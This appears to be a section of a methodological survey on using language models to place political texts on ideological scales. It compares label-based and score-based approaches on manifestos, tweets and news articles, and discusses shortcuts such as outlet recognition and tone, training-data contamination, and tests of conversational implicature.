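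The last two models probably did very poorly because Ncib had them check each sentence against a paragraph that defined right-wing, left-wing and neutral before naming one of them. No manifesto sentence implies all of that. When Ncib left out the definitions, DistilBART's correlation rose to 0.80.

Some of the sentence-level errors are debatable. The experts labelled "We will continue that programme of modernisation" left-wing, while GPT-4o labelled it neutral and Gemini labelled it right-wing. A reader who doesn't know whose programme it is has no better answer than "neutral".

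Putting manifestos from the same party in the right order is harder than telling the parties apart. For the Conservatives, GPT-4o's positions had a correlation of only 0.09 with the experts'. Ncib suggests that Conservative manifestos contain fewer clear signals, but with just six manifestos per party, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.8. The same GPT-4o positions have a correlation of 0.84 with the crowd workers' scores for those manifestos. The low figure may therefore be due to chance or the experts' coding as easily as to the model.

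### Asking for a score and averaging

Ncib's method reduces every sentence to one of three labels before combining them. Le Mens and Gallego (2024), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, ask for a number instead. Their method, which they first posted in 2023, has three steps:

1. Split the material into short pieces, such as tweets or sentences.
2. Ask the model where each piece stands on a scale from 0 to 100, and let it answer "NA" if the piece is not about the subject.
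3. Average the numbers and ignore the NAs.

If *m* of the pieces receive a number, and s_i is the number for piece *i*, the position is

position = (s_1 + … + s_m) / m

The best models' placements correlated at more than 0.90 with both human coding of British manifestos and the voting records of 98 US senators. The models placed each senator using 100 of the senator's tweets. GPT-4o also did well on 36 speeches, in their ten original languages, from a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies.

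Submitting a whole manifesto in one prompt worked about as well as scoring it sentence by sentence for economic policy, but worse for social policy and for ordering manifestos from the same party. The researchers suspect that sentence-by-sentence scores match the human coding better because the coders also worked that way.

A model might do well on old manifestos because its training data included what people have written about them. To check this, Le Mens and Gallego used 899 tweets by members of the Congress that first met in January 2023. About 20 Americans rated each tweet from its text alone, and their average rating was the benchmark. The table shows each model's correlation with it.

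| Model | Tweets scored | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 614 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 557 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 840 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 899 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The check is reliable only for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data end in September 2021. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so it may have seen some of the tweets. GPT-4 reached a correlation of 0.90, which shows that a model can do well without having memorised the tweets, although GPT-4 could have recognised a familiar slogan or party position.

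The comparison is not entirely fair to BERT. BERT had to score every tweet, while GPT-4 skipped 285, mostly ones that human raters also tended to find unpolitical. BERT had also learned from the party of each tweet's author, not from ratings of tweets. GPT-4's lead was much smaller in a further analysis, which used only the 598 tweets that at least 15 people had rated and measured how well each model predicted one person's rating. BERT's correlation was 0.63 on all of these tweets, and GPT-4's was 0.68 on the 554 it had scored.

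The choice of benchmark also affects how well GPT-4 appears to perform. Its ratings correlate at 0.90 with the average rating of about 20 people but at 0.68 with a single person's ratings. Two randomly chosen people's ratings correlate at 0.54, so GPT-4 predicts one person's rating better than another person's rating does, and about as well as the average of five people's ratings.

### Summarising a manifesto before scoring it

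Scoring single sentences discards their context. Benoit, De Marchi and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Analyze Political Texts Through Natural Language Understanding*, instead have models read the whole document. They tested this on 235 manifestos in 21 languages and six issues: the economy, social policy, immigration, European integration, the environment and decentralisation. For each manifesto and issue, the procedure is as follows:

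1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write a summary in English, 300 to 400 words long, of the manifesto's content on that issue.
2. All three models score each of the three summaries from 1 to 7, which gives nine scores. The prompt describes every point on the scale, and a model can answer "NA" if the summary contains no position.
3. The models score the summaries again with three solved examples in the prompt, for another nine scores.
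4. The average of the 18 scores, leaving out any NAs, is the party's position.

Early trials led to several of these choices. Scores were substantially worse when the models skipped the summary or when the scale had descriptions only for its two ends. Translating the manifesto before summarising it tended to lower the correlations. The summaries also let a researcher who can't read Finnish check what the model found in a Finnish manifesto.

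For most issues, the positions correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with those that country specialists had given the same parties in surveys. Including solved examples in the prompt made almost no difference. In a 2026 summary of the published article, Benoit and colleagues report that results from a second run three months later correlated above 0.95 with the first, and that three open models gave consistent results.

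The specialists' own disagreements limit how high the correlation can go. To estimate the limit, the researchers repeatedly split the experts in one survey into two random halves and correlated the halves' average scores. The result was typically around 0.90, which they treat as the upper bound. This is too low, because an average over half the experts is noisier than one over all of them. If the halves correlate at *r*, a standard formula estimates the correlation between two full surveys:

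2r / (1 + r) = 1.8 / 1.9 = 0.95

A model with no error would do slightly better, at about √0.95 = 0.97, because only the survey would contain noise. Results of 0.87 to 0.92 are very good but leave more room for improvement than the researchers suggest.

The correlation was clearly lower for decentralisation. The experts placed parties all along that scale, but nearly every manifesto favours some decentralisation. Human coding of the same manifestos shows the same pattern. Benoit and colleagues conclude that parties leave unpopular positions out of their manifestos and that experts know about these positions from other sources. A model can't infer a position from the text alone if the text gives no hint of it.

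The models also differed when a manifesto did not mention an issue. GPT-4o's summaries tended to infer a position from the party's general outlook, while Claude's and Gemini's were more likely to report only that the manifesto didn't mention it. GPT-4o's summaries therefore led to fewer NAs, which is an advantage only if the researcher wants to know what the party probably thinks rather than what it wrote.

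The low correlation on decentralisation is also the researchers' best evidence that the models were not simply recalling the survey results, because recall would have helped on every issue. The models may still have used general knowledge of the parties. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) gave seven models the names of Japanese and South Korean parties and no text. Asked which of four parties put the most emphasis on an issue, the models were right 58 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for the best fixed answer. A model that recognises the party can therefore get part of the ranking without reading the manifesto.

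### Why scales look better than labels

In this invented example, a model scores four sentences from each of three parties. Scores below 40 count as left, 40 to 60 as centre, and above 60 as right. For simplicity, each sentence has the same gold position as its party.

| Party | Gold position | Model's scores | Sentences labelled correctly | Average | Average with 15 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
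| A | 30 (left) | 10, 50, 15, 45 | 2 of 4 | 30 | 45 (centre) |
| B | 50 (centre) | 30, 70, 45, 55 | 2 of 4 | 50 | 65 (right) |
| C | 70 (right) | 50, 85, 60, 85 | 2 of 4 | 70 | 85 (right) |

The model labels only half of the sentences correctly, but its errors within each party cancel out, so all three averages are exactly right. Real errors cancel less neatly. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 100 sentences has a standard error of 20/√100 = 2 points. Errors that all go in the same direction don't cancel, however many sentences are averaged.

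The last column shows what happens if the model places every sentence 15 points too far to the right. Two of the three parties now get the wrong label, but the correlation with the gold positions is still a perfect 1. The formula for the correlation between gold positions x and model positions y shows why:

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √(Σ(x_i − x̄)² · Σ(y_i − ȳ)²)

Only differences from the averages x̄ and ȳ enter it. Adding 15 to every y also adds 15 to ȳ, so nothing changes.

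Both effects occur in real data. Averaging is the main reason GPT-4o's labels for manifesto sentences produced a correlation of 0.97 despite a macro-F1 of 0.66. *How Green Is Your Manifesto?* (Corti and Siraj, 2026) reports a constant shift. Corti and Siraj had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the sentences of 41 manifestos from the 2024 European elections on environmental protection and climate change, then averaged the scores across sentences and models. For the 25 parties that could be compared with an expert survey, the models' ranking agreed strongly with the experts', but the models consistently placed the parties closer to the green end than the experts did.

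Corti and Siraj attribute the shift to the difference between what parties promise and what they do. It may also come partly from the scales, because the models' scale had no separate neutral midpoint and the researchers had to convert the experts' scores to fit it. Averaging over three models does not remove a shift that all three share. Each batch of sentences also began with the party's name. The researchers told the models to ignore it, but the rankings may still partly reflect what the models learned about the parties in training.

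The Asian study found a larger gap between how well models ranked parties and how well they judged a party's level. When the same seven models placed one party on a four-step scale of emphasis, they chose the right step 22 percent of the time, compared with the 38 percent they would have scored by always answering "not a stated priority". When Attia and Chudziak put the correct values in the prompt, accuracy rose to 96 percent, so the models could use the scale but did not know the values.

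A high correlation is also easier to get when the texts come from parties that are far apart. On the congressional tweets, GPT-4's correlation is 0.90 overall but below 0.70 within either party, because much of the overall figure comes from distinguishing Democrats from Republicans. The party average is therefore a fair baseline for scaling, as in the test on the Swiss parliament.

The texts also differ in how openly they state a political position. Manifestos are written to tell voters where a party stands, and a sentence like "Competition and open markets are by far the best guarantee of wealth creation" leaves little to infer about the party's economic views. News headlines are rarely as explicit. Haroon and colleagues give the example of a video titled "Haberman says Trump has been diminished but isn't dead politically", which GPT-4o labelled neutral at first, then liberal when told that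 CNN had published it. High correlations on manifestos are therefore weak evidence that a model can infer an ideology the writer leaves unstated.

### Objections to each kind of gold label

A further problem with labels is that a speech labelled by its speaker's party may contain nothing partisan. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which systems had to decide whether a parliamentary speech came from the left or the right, and the labels were based on the speaker's party. The best system, a classifier trained on the organisers' labels, had a macro-F1 of 0.83 on British speeches but averaged only 0.66 over all the parliaments. Some of the errors are probably on speeches that contain nothing partisan. No team prompted a model for the label.

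The other kinds of gold label have weaknesses of their own.

| Gold label | What it records | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Outlet's rating | The general leaning of a newspaper or channel | A recipe and an editorial get the same label |
| Experts' rating of an article | The judgement of a few readers | A cut-off separates articles that are almost identical |
| Slant of the people who share a text | Its audience | People also share texts to mock them, and many texts have few shares |
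| Coding of single sentences | The judgement of people reading one sentence | Experts and crowd workers disagree |
| Expert survey | A party's reputation, including its conduct | The experts may know things that are not in the text |
| Manifesto Project coding | How much of a manifesto is about each position | Coders are unreliable, and counting sentences misses how strong a position is |
| Votes in parliament | Behaviour | Politicians may vote with their party against their own views |

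These differences can change how well a model appears to perform. GPT-4o's F1 on neutral sentences in British manifestos was 0.64 against the experts' labels, but 0.28 against the crowd workers' labels for the same sentences. Ncib suggests that the experts coded more consistently, but GPT-4o's criteria for "neutral" may also just be closer to theirs.

The labels for the YouTube videos may be less accurate than GPT-4o. GPT-4o's best accuracy against those labels was 74 percent, but it agreed with a specialist on 79 percent of the 561 videos the specialist labelled by hand.

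The Manifesto Project has coded more than 5,000 manifestos sentence by sentence, and the main worry is how reliable its coders are. Benoit and colleagues cite an experiment in which trained coders' reliability was typically between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model's low correlation with this coding may therefore be due to the coders' errors.

### Choosing between a label and a scale

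Scaling suits questions about parties and politicians, such as which of two parties is further to the left, or whether a party has moved since the last election. Researchers should have enough text to average over and check that the model can order manifestos from the same party as well as tell parties apart. Scaling also costs little. Le Mens and Gallego paid about $1.50 to have GPT-4 score 900 tweets, compared with £1,626 for human raters.

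A researcher who needs a party's exact position, for example to tell whether it supports a carbon tax or has crossed from the centre to the right, needs the average difference between the model's scores and the benchmark as well as the correlation. A constant shift in the model's scores will show up in that average, and the researcher can subtract it if it is similar for all parties.

Labels are the right choice when each text matters individually, as when an archive sorts articles by leaning. If the labels only have to reflect the outlet, a list of outlet ratings is cheaper than a language model and probably just as accurate. If they have to reflect the article itself, people should assign the gold labels after reading it without knowing where it appeared, and the model shouldn't see the outlet's name either.

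Estimating how much of a news feed leans right falls between the two tasks. Random errors will largely cancel out, but a model that labels too many articles "centre" will underestimate the share however large the feed is. Researchers can label a random sample by hand, measure how often the model confuses each pair of labels, and use those rates to correct the estimate.

Testing whether a model can infer an ideology that the writer only implies requires labels on individual texts. Averaging over a manifesto would hide the model's failures, and most of its correct answers would come from sentences that state their position openly. The texts should hint at a position without naming a party or a policy. Human readers should label the same texts, and both they and the model should be allowed to answer "can't tell".

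## Checking whether correct answers come from shortcuts

A model that labels an article conservative because Fox News published it will usually be right, but it has inferred nothing from the article's text. The publisher's name is a *shortcut*, a cue that correlates with the correct answer in the test data and lets a model skip the inference the tester wants to measure. Shortcuts produce correct answers too, so a high score can't rule them out. The tester has to change the material so that the shortcut and the intended inference lead to different answers.

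| Shortcut | Invented example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the author or outlet | The model recognises a senator's slogan and gives the senator's known position | Ask for an answer from the name alone, then mask the names in the text |
| Linking a topic to a party | Every post about border security counts as Republican | Swap the party, or use Democrats who want tighter borders |
| Reading tone as ideology | Every harsh article about Trump counts as left-wing | Rewrite the article in a different tone with the same facts |
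| Having seen the labelled data | The model repeats a label from its training data | Use texts written after the training data ends |

Asking the model for its reasons is a poor substitute for these tests. In *The Explanation Makes Sense* (Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues, 2026), 124 people classified news articles as left, centre or right before and after seeing a GPT model's label and explanation. They became more confident whether or not the label matched the publisher's leaning. Compared with brief explanations, detailed ones roughly tripled the odds that participants would change their answer.

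### Recalling a reputation and reading a text

O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 a list of the US senators who served from 2015 to 2017, with nothing the senators had written, and asked it to place each on a left–right scale. The scores, averaged over many shuffled versions of the list, correlated at 0.97 with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure based on votes in Congress. Even within the two parties, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.72. So a model that recognises the author of a speech can place the author accurately without relying on what the speech says.

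The researchers then had GPT-3.5 score 250 tweets from each senator and compared the averages with the scores it had given the senators' names. With the best prompt, the overall correlation was 0.94, but much of that comes from telling Democrats and Republicans apart. Among Republicans alone, the correlation was 0.29 when the model scored every tweet and 0.0 when it scored only those it judged ideological. It rose to 0.47 when the model also wrote out its reasoning, though with only 54 Republican senators, the true value for that prompt could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.65.

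GPT-3.5 therefore had good information about how conservative each Republican was, but recovered much less of this from the tweets. The tweets are part of the difficulty, since an earlier method based on word counts also had trouble ordering Republicans. O'Hagan and Schein call language models "Zeitgeist machines" because the models' scores reflect what the public believes about a politician.

Any test with well-known speakers or outlets should report how well the model scores when it sees only the name. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) includes such a baseline for news outlets. If adding the text raises that score only a little, the test is weak evidence that the model is reading the text. A prompt can also supply the shortcut. One prompt that Wang and colleagues tried lists more than 60 outlets by leaning, so a model that finds the outlet's name in an article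 can look up the answer in the prompt.

A model can't rely on a speaker's reputation when the speaker is invented. O'Hagan and Schein wrote 24 versions of a dinner conversation about a new community garden. In one, the father mutters "these people" and says he goes to work every day and this is what he sees. In another, the mother complains that people used to sleep on that land and now can't, because someone wanted to grow fancy tomatoes. Neither parent mentions a party or a policy. GPT-4's scores closely matched the researchers' impressions, which put this father on the right and this mother on the left. This is good evidence that a model can infer a leaning without recognising the speaker, although the two researchers' judgement was the only standard.

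### Masking and swapping names

For real texts, the usual method is to replace names with placeholders. Sage and Greco tried two versions in their work on evasive answers. The simpler version replaces every name with the same word, so "Smith criticised Jones" becomes "PERSON criticised PERSON". The second version numbers the placeholders, so a reader can still tell who criticised whom. Numbered placeholders make a better test because a drop in the score is less likely to come from confusion about who did what.

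Masking names still leaves plenty of clues to who wrote a text. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) masked the names, parties and hashtags in 1,075 posts by three Spanish party leaders, then had gpt-oss-20b play people with various values and react to each post. A post that speaks for the government still points to the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. On a scale from −1 (reject) to 1 (support), the masked posts averaged 0.47 for Sánchez, 0.28 for the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo and −0.35 for Santiago Abascal of the radical-right party Vox. Abascal's low score may reflect the content of his posts, or the model may have recognised him as their author.

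Swapping names gives a clearer answer because the text stays the same. Yeste and colleagues also showed every post under each leader's name. Adding the name of Sánchez or Feijóo lowered average support by 0.10, and adding Abascal's lowered it by 0.19. They measured simulated reactions rather than ideology labels, but the method works for both.

Using a keyword search, the researchers found that 46 percent of the posts were implausible under at least one of the names. Support dropped more when the post and name were an implausible pairing, so the model may have been reacting partly to the mismatch. A tester who swaps names should choose texts that either person could have written.

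### Encoders that recognise the newspaper

Trained encoders can use the same shortcut without any prior knowledge of the outlets. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets with AllSides labels. Only 3.1 percent of the articles had a different label from their outlet. They trained BERT twice and tested it both times on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets.

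| BERT's training data | Macro-F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Includes other articles from the 12 test outlets | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Contains nothing from those outlets | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| None (always gives the most common label) | 0.20 | 0.42 |

BERT did about as well as random guessing on articles from outlets that weren't in its training data. The researchers had removed author and outlet names from the articles, but BERT could evidently still identify the outlets. When they trained it to name the outlet instead, it was right 80 percent of the time.

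To discourage this, they first trained BERT on sets of three articles. An article *a* comes with an article *p* that has the same leaning but a different publisher, and an article *n* that has the same publisher but a different leaning. If D is the distance between two articles' vectors, the training minimises

L = max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

This moves articles with the same leaning closer together and articles from the same publisher further apart, until the two distances differ by at least ε. Macro-F1 on new outlets rose to 0.48, still far below 0.80.

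Other encoders learn the quirks of a dataset. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) tested nine existing models on 12 datasets. A model trained on short political statements written by GPT-4 scored 0.82 on that dataset but 0.17 on Baly and colleagues' articles, the same score as a model that always gives one answer when three classes are equally common. Another model, trained to tell left from right on a different set of GPT-4's statements, scored 0.99 on its own dataset and 0.81 on the first set. On the datasets GPT-4 had not written, it scored between 0.43 and 0.58, where guessing would give about 0.50. This model may have learned how GPT-4 writes left-wing and right-wing statements, or it may need very explicit text.

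Volf and Simko also found that some datasets share articles. About half of one news collection also appears in Baly and colleagues' data. A model trained on that data scored 0.75 on the collection, higher than its 0.65 on Baly and colleagues' own data. Testing a model on a second dataset therefore proves little until someone has checked the two datasets for duplicates.

### Reading tone as ideology

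An article that criticises Donald Trump harshly is more likely to come from the left, but conservatives criticise him too, and a left-wing article can report his successes calmly. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, June 2026) tested how strongly models rely on tone, using 9,830 AllSides articles with labels from four sources: AllSides' own experts, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B with a zero-shot prompt, and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on AllSides labels.

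Zero-shot GPT-4o-mini scored a macro-F1 of 0.501 against the experts, Llama scored 0.546, and the fine-tuned model scored 0.725. The appendix reports 0.694 for the fine-tuned model with 2,000 training examples and does not explain the difference. Fine-tuning on only 300 examples lowered the score to 0.25.

The effect of tone was estimated as follows:

1. Llama-3.3-70B lists the people and ideas in each article and rates the article's sentiment towards each from −1 to 1.
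2. A second Llama model links these to AllSides' topic tags, such as "Donald Trump" or "Healthcare", which gives each article a sentiment score per topic.
3. Each ideology label becomes a number: 0 for left, 1 for centre and 2 for right.
4. One program predicts an article's sentiment scores from its topics alone, and another predicts its label from the same topics. Both learn from other articles.
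5. Subtracting the predictions leaves the part of the sentiment and the part of the label that the choice of topics doesn't explain.
6. A regression measures how far the leftover label moves with the leftover sentiment.

This procedure is called *double machine learning*, after the two predictions in step 4. For a single topic, with leftover sentiment d_i and leftover label y_i for article *i*, the effect is

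θ = Σ d_i · y_i / Σ d_i²

Suppose articles tagged "Donald Trump" and "Immigration" have an average sentiment towards Trump of −0.3 and an average label of 1.2. An article with a sentiment of 0.1 and the label "right" (2) is 0.4 more positive towards Trump and 0.8 further right than those averages. If most articles follow this pattern, θ is positive. Chatterjee estimated the effects of 20 topics at once, and six had a statistically significant effect on all four sets of labels. The table shows how far the label moves when sentiment rises by one standard deviation.

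| Topic | Experts | GPT-4o-mini, zero-shot | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | Llama-3.3-70B, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | +0.043 | +0.086 | +0.045 | +0.106 |
| Republican Party | +0.037 | +0.046 | +0.028 | +0.050 |
| Healthcare | −0.029 | −0.032 | −0.031 | −0.042 |
| Barack Obama | −0.038 | −0.049 | −0.038 | −0.057 |
| Hillary Clinton | −0.044 | −0.060 | −0.048 | −0.063 |
| Democratic Party | −0.046 | −0.054 | −0.047 | −0.051 |

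For Trump, the experts' figure is equivalent to about 4 articles in 100 moving one category to the right, and Llama's to about 11. Chatterjee's conclusion that zero-shot models inflate the effect two- to threefold holds only for Trump. On the other five topics, the models' effects are 1.1 to 1.5 times the experts', and the confidence intervals overlap. Fine-tuning brought GPT-4o-mini closer to the experts on every topic except the Republican Party, where it overshot. Llama was more accurate than zero-shot GPT-4o-mini but relied more on tone, with larger effects on nearly every topic.

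Elections may provide another shortcut. When Chatterjee grouped related topics, warmer sentiment about elections and campaigns moved both zero-shot models' labels significantly to the right. The effects on the experts' and the fine-tuned model's labels were smaller and not significant. However, the intervals for zero-shot GPT-4o-mini and the experts overlap, so the evidence that those two differ is weak.

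Chatterjee attributes the inflated effects to the models having learned in training to treat sentiment towards a polarising figure as a strong sign of ideology, an assumption that fine-tuning on human labels weakened. The effects may also come from how the articles were labelled. If AllSides labels nearly always match the outlet, they can't depend much on the tone of a single article. A model that sees only the text has to rely mostly on content and tone, so its labels will depend on tone more than the experts' do. Fine-tuning could then reduce the effect by teaching the model to recognise outlets, as BERT learned to do. Testing the fine-tuned model on outlets it wasn't trained on would show whether this happened.

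Another problem with Llama's figures is that the same model measured the sentiment and assigned the labels. If it misclassifies an ironic article as praise for Trump, it may also label the article right-wing, which strengthens the apparent link between sentiment and label. No human checked the sentiment scores.

The study is also observational, since Chatterjee measured the tone of existing articles without changing it. Articles hostile to Trump differ from friendly ones in many other ways, including the facts they select, the people they quote and the words they use for immigrants. The method accounts for an article's topics but not for these differences or for the outlet, so the estimates can't show that tone itself caused a label. Testing that would require rewriting each article in a warmer or colder tone, keeping the facts and the argument, and comparing the labels for the two versions.

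### Guessing party from ordinary conversation

Models can also infer a person's party from talk that is barely political. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, from March 2026, reports a test on two American websites. From Debate.org, the researchers used 22,265 arguments by 3,511 users whose profiles said they were Republicans or Democrats. On Reddit, they selected about 1,000 users well received in a conservative forum and 1,000 from a Democratic one, then collected up to 100 recent comments by each user from other forums.

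GPT-4o guessed the party from each text and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers classified each user by counting only the texts with the highest confidence ratings. The table shows macro-F1, for which random guessing would give 0.50.

| What GPT-4o classified | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Single texts on any subject | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| Users, from texts on general subjects | 0.685 | 0.799 |
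| Users, from texts on politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

On Reddit, general conversation revealed users' ideology almost as well as political discussion did. Some text labelled as general is still political, such as the arguments about abortion in Debate.org's "health" category. GPT-4o did better on religion, science and health than on sport, music and fashion. Accuracy remained well above chance when the researchers removed texts that a classifier flagged as political.

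GPT-4o had only a small advantage over simpler methods on individual texts. It scored 0.619 on Debate.org's general subjects, compared with 0.612 for a trained classifier that only weighs words. Its lead was larger when the task was to classify users instead of individual texts.

The researchers also looked at which words appeared in the texts that GPT-4o classified confidently. Republicans and Democrats used some of these words, such as "abortion" and "minimum wage", about equally often. GPT-4o was more accurate than usual on texts containing such words, so it must have used something about how the writer discussed the topic, rather than just linking each topic to a party.

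Cultural cues, by contrast, can suggest a writer's party even when the writer has implied nothing about politics, as when someone says they like their Rivian electric car. Democrats were more likely to mention Rivian or Taylor Swift, so a model that answers "Democrat" has made a reasonable guess based on what such people tend to believe, without interpreting anything the writer meant. Success at this task is therefore weak evidence that a model understands implicature.

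### Test items in the training data

A prompted model's training data may include both the test texts and their labels. Baly and colleagues published their labeled articles in 2020, and Chatterjee's collection builds on theirs. The Debate.org data, including each user's party, are also public. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders usually can't search it for test items the way Volf and Simko searched their datasets for duplicates.

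Dates can help show whether a model memorised its answers. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, and the researchers identified their Reddit users in September 2024 and then collected each one's latest comments, so most of the comments are probably too new for GPT-4o to have seen. Since it classified Reddit users more accurately than those on Debate.org, memorised answers are unlikely to explain its success.

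A lower score on new texts can have other causes, because the new texts may simply be harder. Human readers can provide a comparison if they label both sets:

unexplained drop = (model on old − model on new) − (readers on old − readers on new)

If a model's score falls from 0.80 to 0.68 while readers' scores fall from 0.85 to 0.81, the unexplained drop is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08. With 240 items in each set, the margin of error is about 0.10, so detecting a drop this small would take a larger test. The model may also do worse because its training data doesn't cover the new events. The tester can partly correct for this by describing the events in the prompt.

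The tester can also edit an old speech so that it implies the opposite. A model that has memorised the label will tend to give the original answer.

### Telling context from a shortcut

Human readers also use many of these cues, and often should. Masking the speaker of a phrase like "thoughts and prayers" removes part of its meaning, so a model's failure after masking doesn't show that it was relying on a shortcut.

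*Bias in LLMs as Annotators* uses the Austrian experiment described earlier to compare how strongly such cues affect people and models. Human coders' ratings changed only in response to the names of the Greens and the far-right FPÖ, while the four language models' ratings also changed in response to the names of the two centrist parties. In comparable analyses, the Greens' name made a "positive" rating 22 percentage points more likely among human coders and 46 points more likely among the models. A simpler analysis put the models' figure at 14 points, so the size of the difference between people and models is uncertain. Coders were asked what each statement conveyed, and many statements were clear enough to judge without knowing the party.

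A model can legitimately use what it knows about a speaker to interpret a text, but it is taking a shortcut if it answers from that knowledge alone. A tester can check for this by keeping the speaker the same and changing the text. Suppose a senator with a long record of opposing gun control posts, "I was wrong about background checks." A model that uses the record to interpret the post will recognise that the senator has changed position, while one that relies on reputation will still answer that the senator is against background checks.

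Some cues also become less reliable when politics changes. Before Elon Musk endorsed Trump in 2024, enthusiasm for Tesla was a plausible sign of a liberal, and a model that learned this association may now misjudge Tesla's fans. Yeste and colleagues found a similar pattern in Spain. When gpt-oss-20b simulated right-wing people, they preferred Feijóo to Abascal, and Abascal to Sánchez. Right-wing Spaniards had the same order of preference in every monthly survey from April 2022 to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 surveys since then, because many had moved towards Abascal. The model probably missed this shift because its training data end in June 2024, though the comparison can't prove it.

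Testers can update the context they write into a prompt, but not the associations a model learned in training. If they expect the model to use a speaker's record, they should therefore supply that record, with dates, and test it on speakers who have recently changed sides.

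## Deciding what a low score says about reasoning

Shortcuts can earn a model a better score than its understanding deserves. The opposite mistake is to treat a low score as proof that a model can't reason about what people mean. That argument has four steps:

1. The task requires inference from context.
2. A prompted model does badly at it.
3. A model trained on labelled examples does well, so the task is feasible.
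4. The prompted model therefore lacks a general ability to reason.

Each step of this argument needs its own evidence, although the IMPOLS results seem to fit the argument well. Qwen2.5-7B did no better than random guessing, while trained systems scored up to 0.95.

### Checking each step

A task can require more than inference, such as knowing what CLARITY's organisers mean by "ambivalent". A model can also skip the inference if a shortcut leads to the correct label.

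It is easy to work out how a misunderstood label affects the score on a yes-or-no test with equal classes. Let c be the share of passages that a model interprets correctly, and u the share of those for which it then picks the label the testers intended. If it guesses on the passages it can't interpret,

accuracy = c · u + (1 − c) / 2

A low score doesn't show whether a model misunderstood the labels or the passages. If two models each label half of the passages they misinterpret as intended, they can get the same score for different reasons. A model that interprets 90 percent of the passages correctly but picks the intended label for only 60 percent of those scores 0.54 + 0.05 = 0.59. A model that interprets only 18 percent correctly but always picks the intended label for those scores 0.18 + 0.41 = 0.59.

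Testers can check the likeliest causes of a low score separately:

| Possible cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined label | "Not bona fide true" in the IMPOLS prompt | Add the annotators' definition |
| Missing context | Italian passages without speaker or date | Supply both |
| Small model | Qwen2.5-7B | Give the same prompt to a large current model |
| Disputed gold label | Evasive answers that divided the annotators | Score the unanimous items separately |

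An encoder's success shows only that the labels follow a pattern it can learn, which may have little to do with meaning. The encoder was also trained on many examples of how the annotators use their labels, so people new to the task would be a fairer comparison for a prompted model. If educated Italians who received only the IMPOLS prompt also scored about 0.50, the model's low score would be due to the prompt.

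A conclusion about *general* reasoning also requires evidence from more than one task. A model with a general deficit should fail wherever people imply things, including in everyday conversation, which requires no knowledge of Italian parties or linguists' labels. Everyday implicature is therefore a good control.

### Ordinary implicature in the first tests

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 short exchanges. In one, Esther asks "Can you come to my party on Friday?" and Juan replies "I have to work". The model had to decide whether the reply means yes or no. Human annotators got 86.2 percent right on average.

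Models that had only learned to predict text did poorly. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 57.7 percent, and no such model scored more than 61 percent. *Instruction tuning*, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, helped a lot if each training example had its own instruction. OpenAI's models of this kind scored between 71 and 82 percent, with GPT-4, a later addition to the study, at the top. Models whose developers had written one instruction for a whole dataset scored 56 and 61 percent. OpenAI did not publish its training methods, so the cause is uncertain for its models. But Cohere offered the same model with and without this tuning. With five solved examples in the prompt, the tuned version scored 75 percent and the untuned one 65 percent.

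Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4's score from 82.0 to 86.5 percent, level with the human average. It helped with an exchange that models persistently got wrong: "Is there a bus I can get to the station?" "You can't rely on it." The reply implies that there is a bus. With five examples alone, GPT-4 missed this under all six prompt wordings, but when it wrote out its reasoning, it was right under five of them. However, one of OpenAI's older models fell from 74.5 to 67.3 percent with chain-of-thought.

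A zero-shot score can understate what a model can do. Cohere's tuned model scored 60 percent with no examples and 73 percent with one, and a single example can hardly teach a model to understand implicature. Giving the examples random labels did not lower the score, so the examples mainly showed the model what kind of answer to give.

Both people and models found implicatures harder when they depended on context, as when someone offered a nightcap replies "I've gotta get up early." In Italian speeches, too, the best trained system had the most trouble with implicatures of this kind.

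### Ordinary implicature in 2026

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight newer models 718 exchanges from the collection that Ruis and colleagues used. Gemini 3.5 Flash got 85.8 percent right, about the same as people, when the prompt asked only for the answer and its extended reasoning was switched off or minimised. The English exchanges have long been public, so they could have been in its training data. However, it did slightly better (88.9 percent) on Chinese versions that the researchers adapted for this study, so memory is unlikely to be the main explanation for its score.

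The other models were well behind. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 66 percent on the English exchanges, while Qwen3-4B, a very small model, scored 75 percent. DeepSeek did better than Qwen3-4B on all ten of the study's other English tasks, so the yes-or-no format may have lowered its score.

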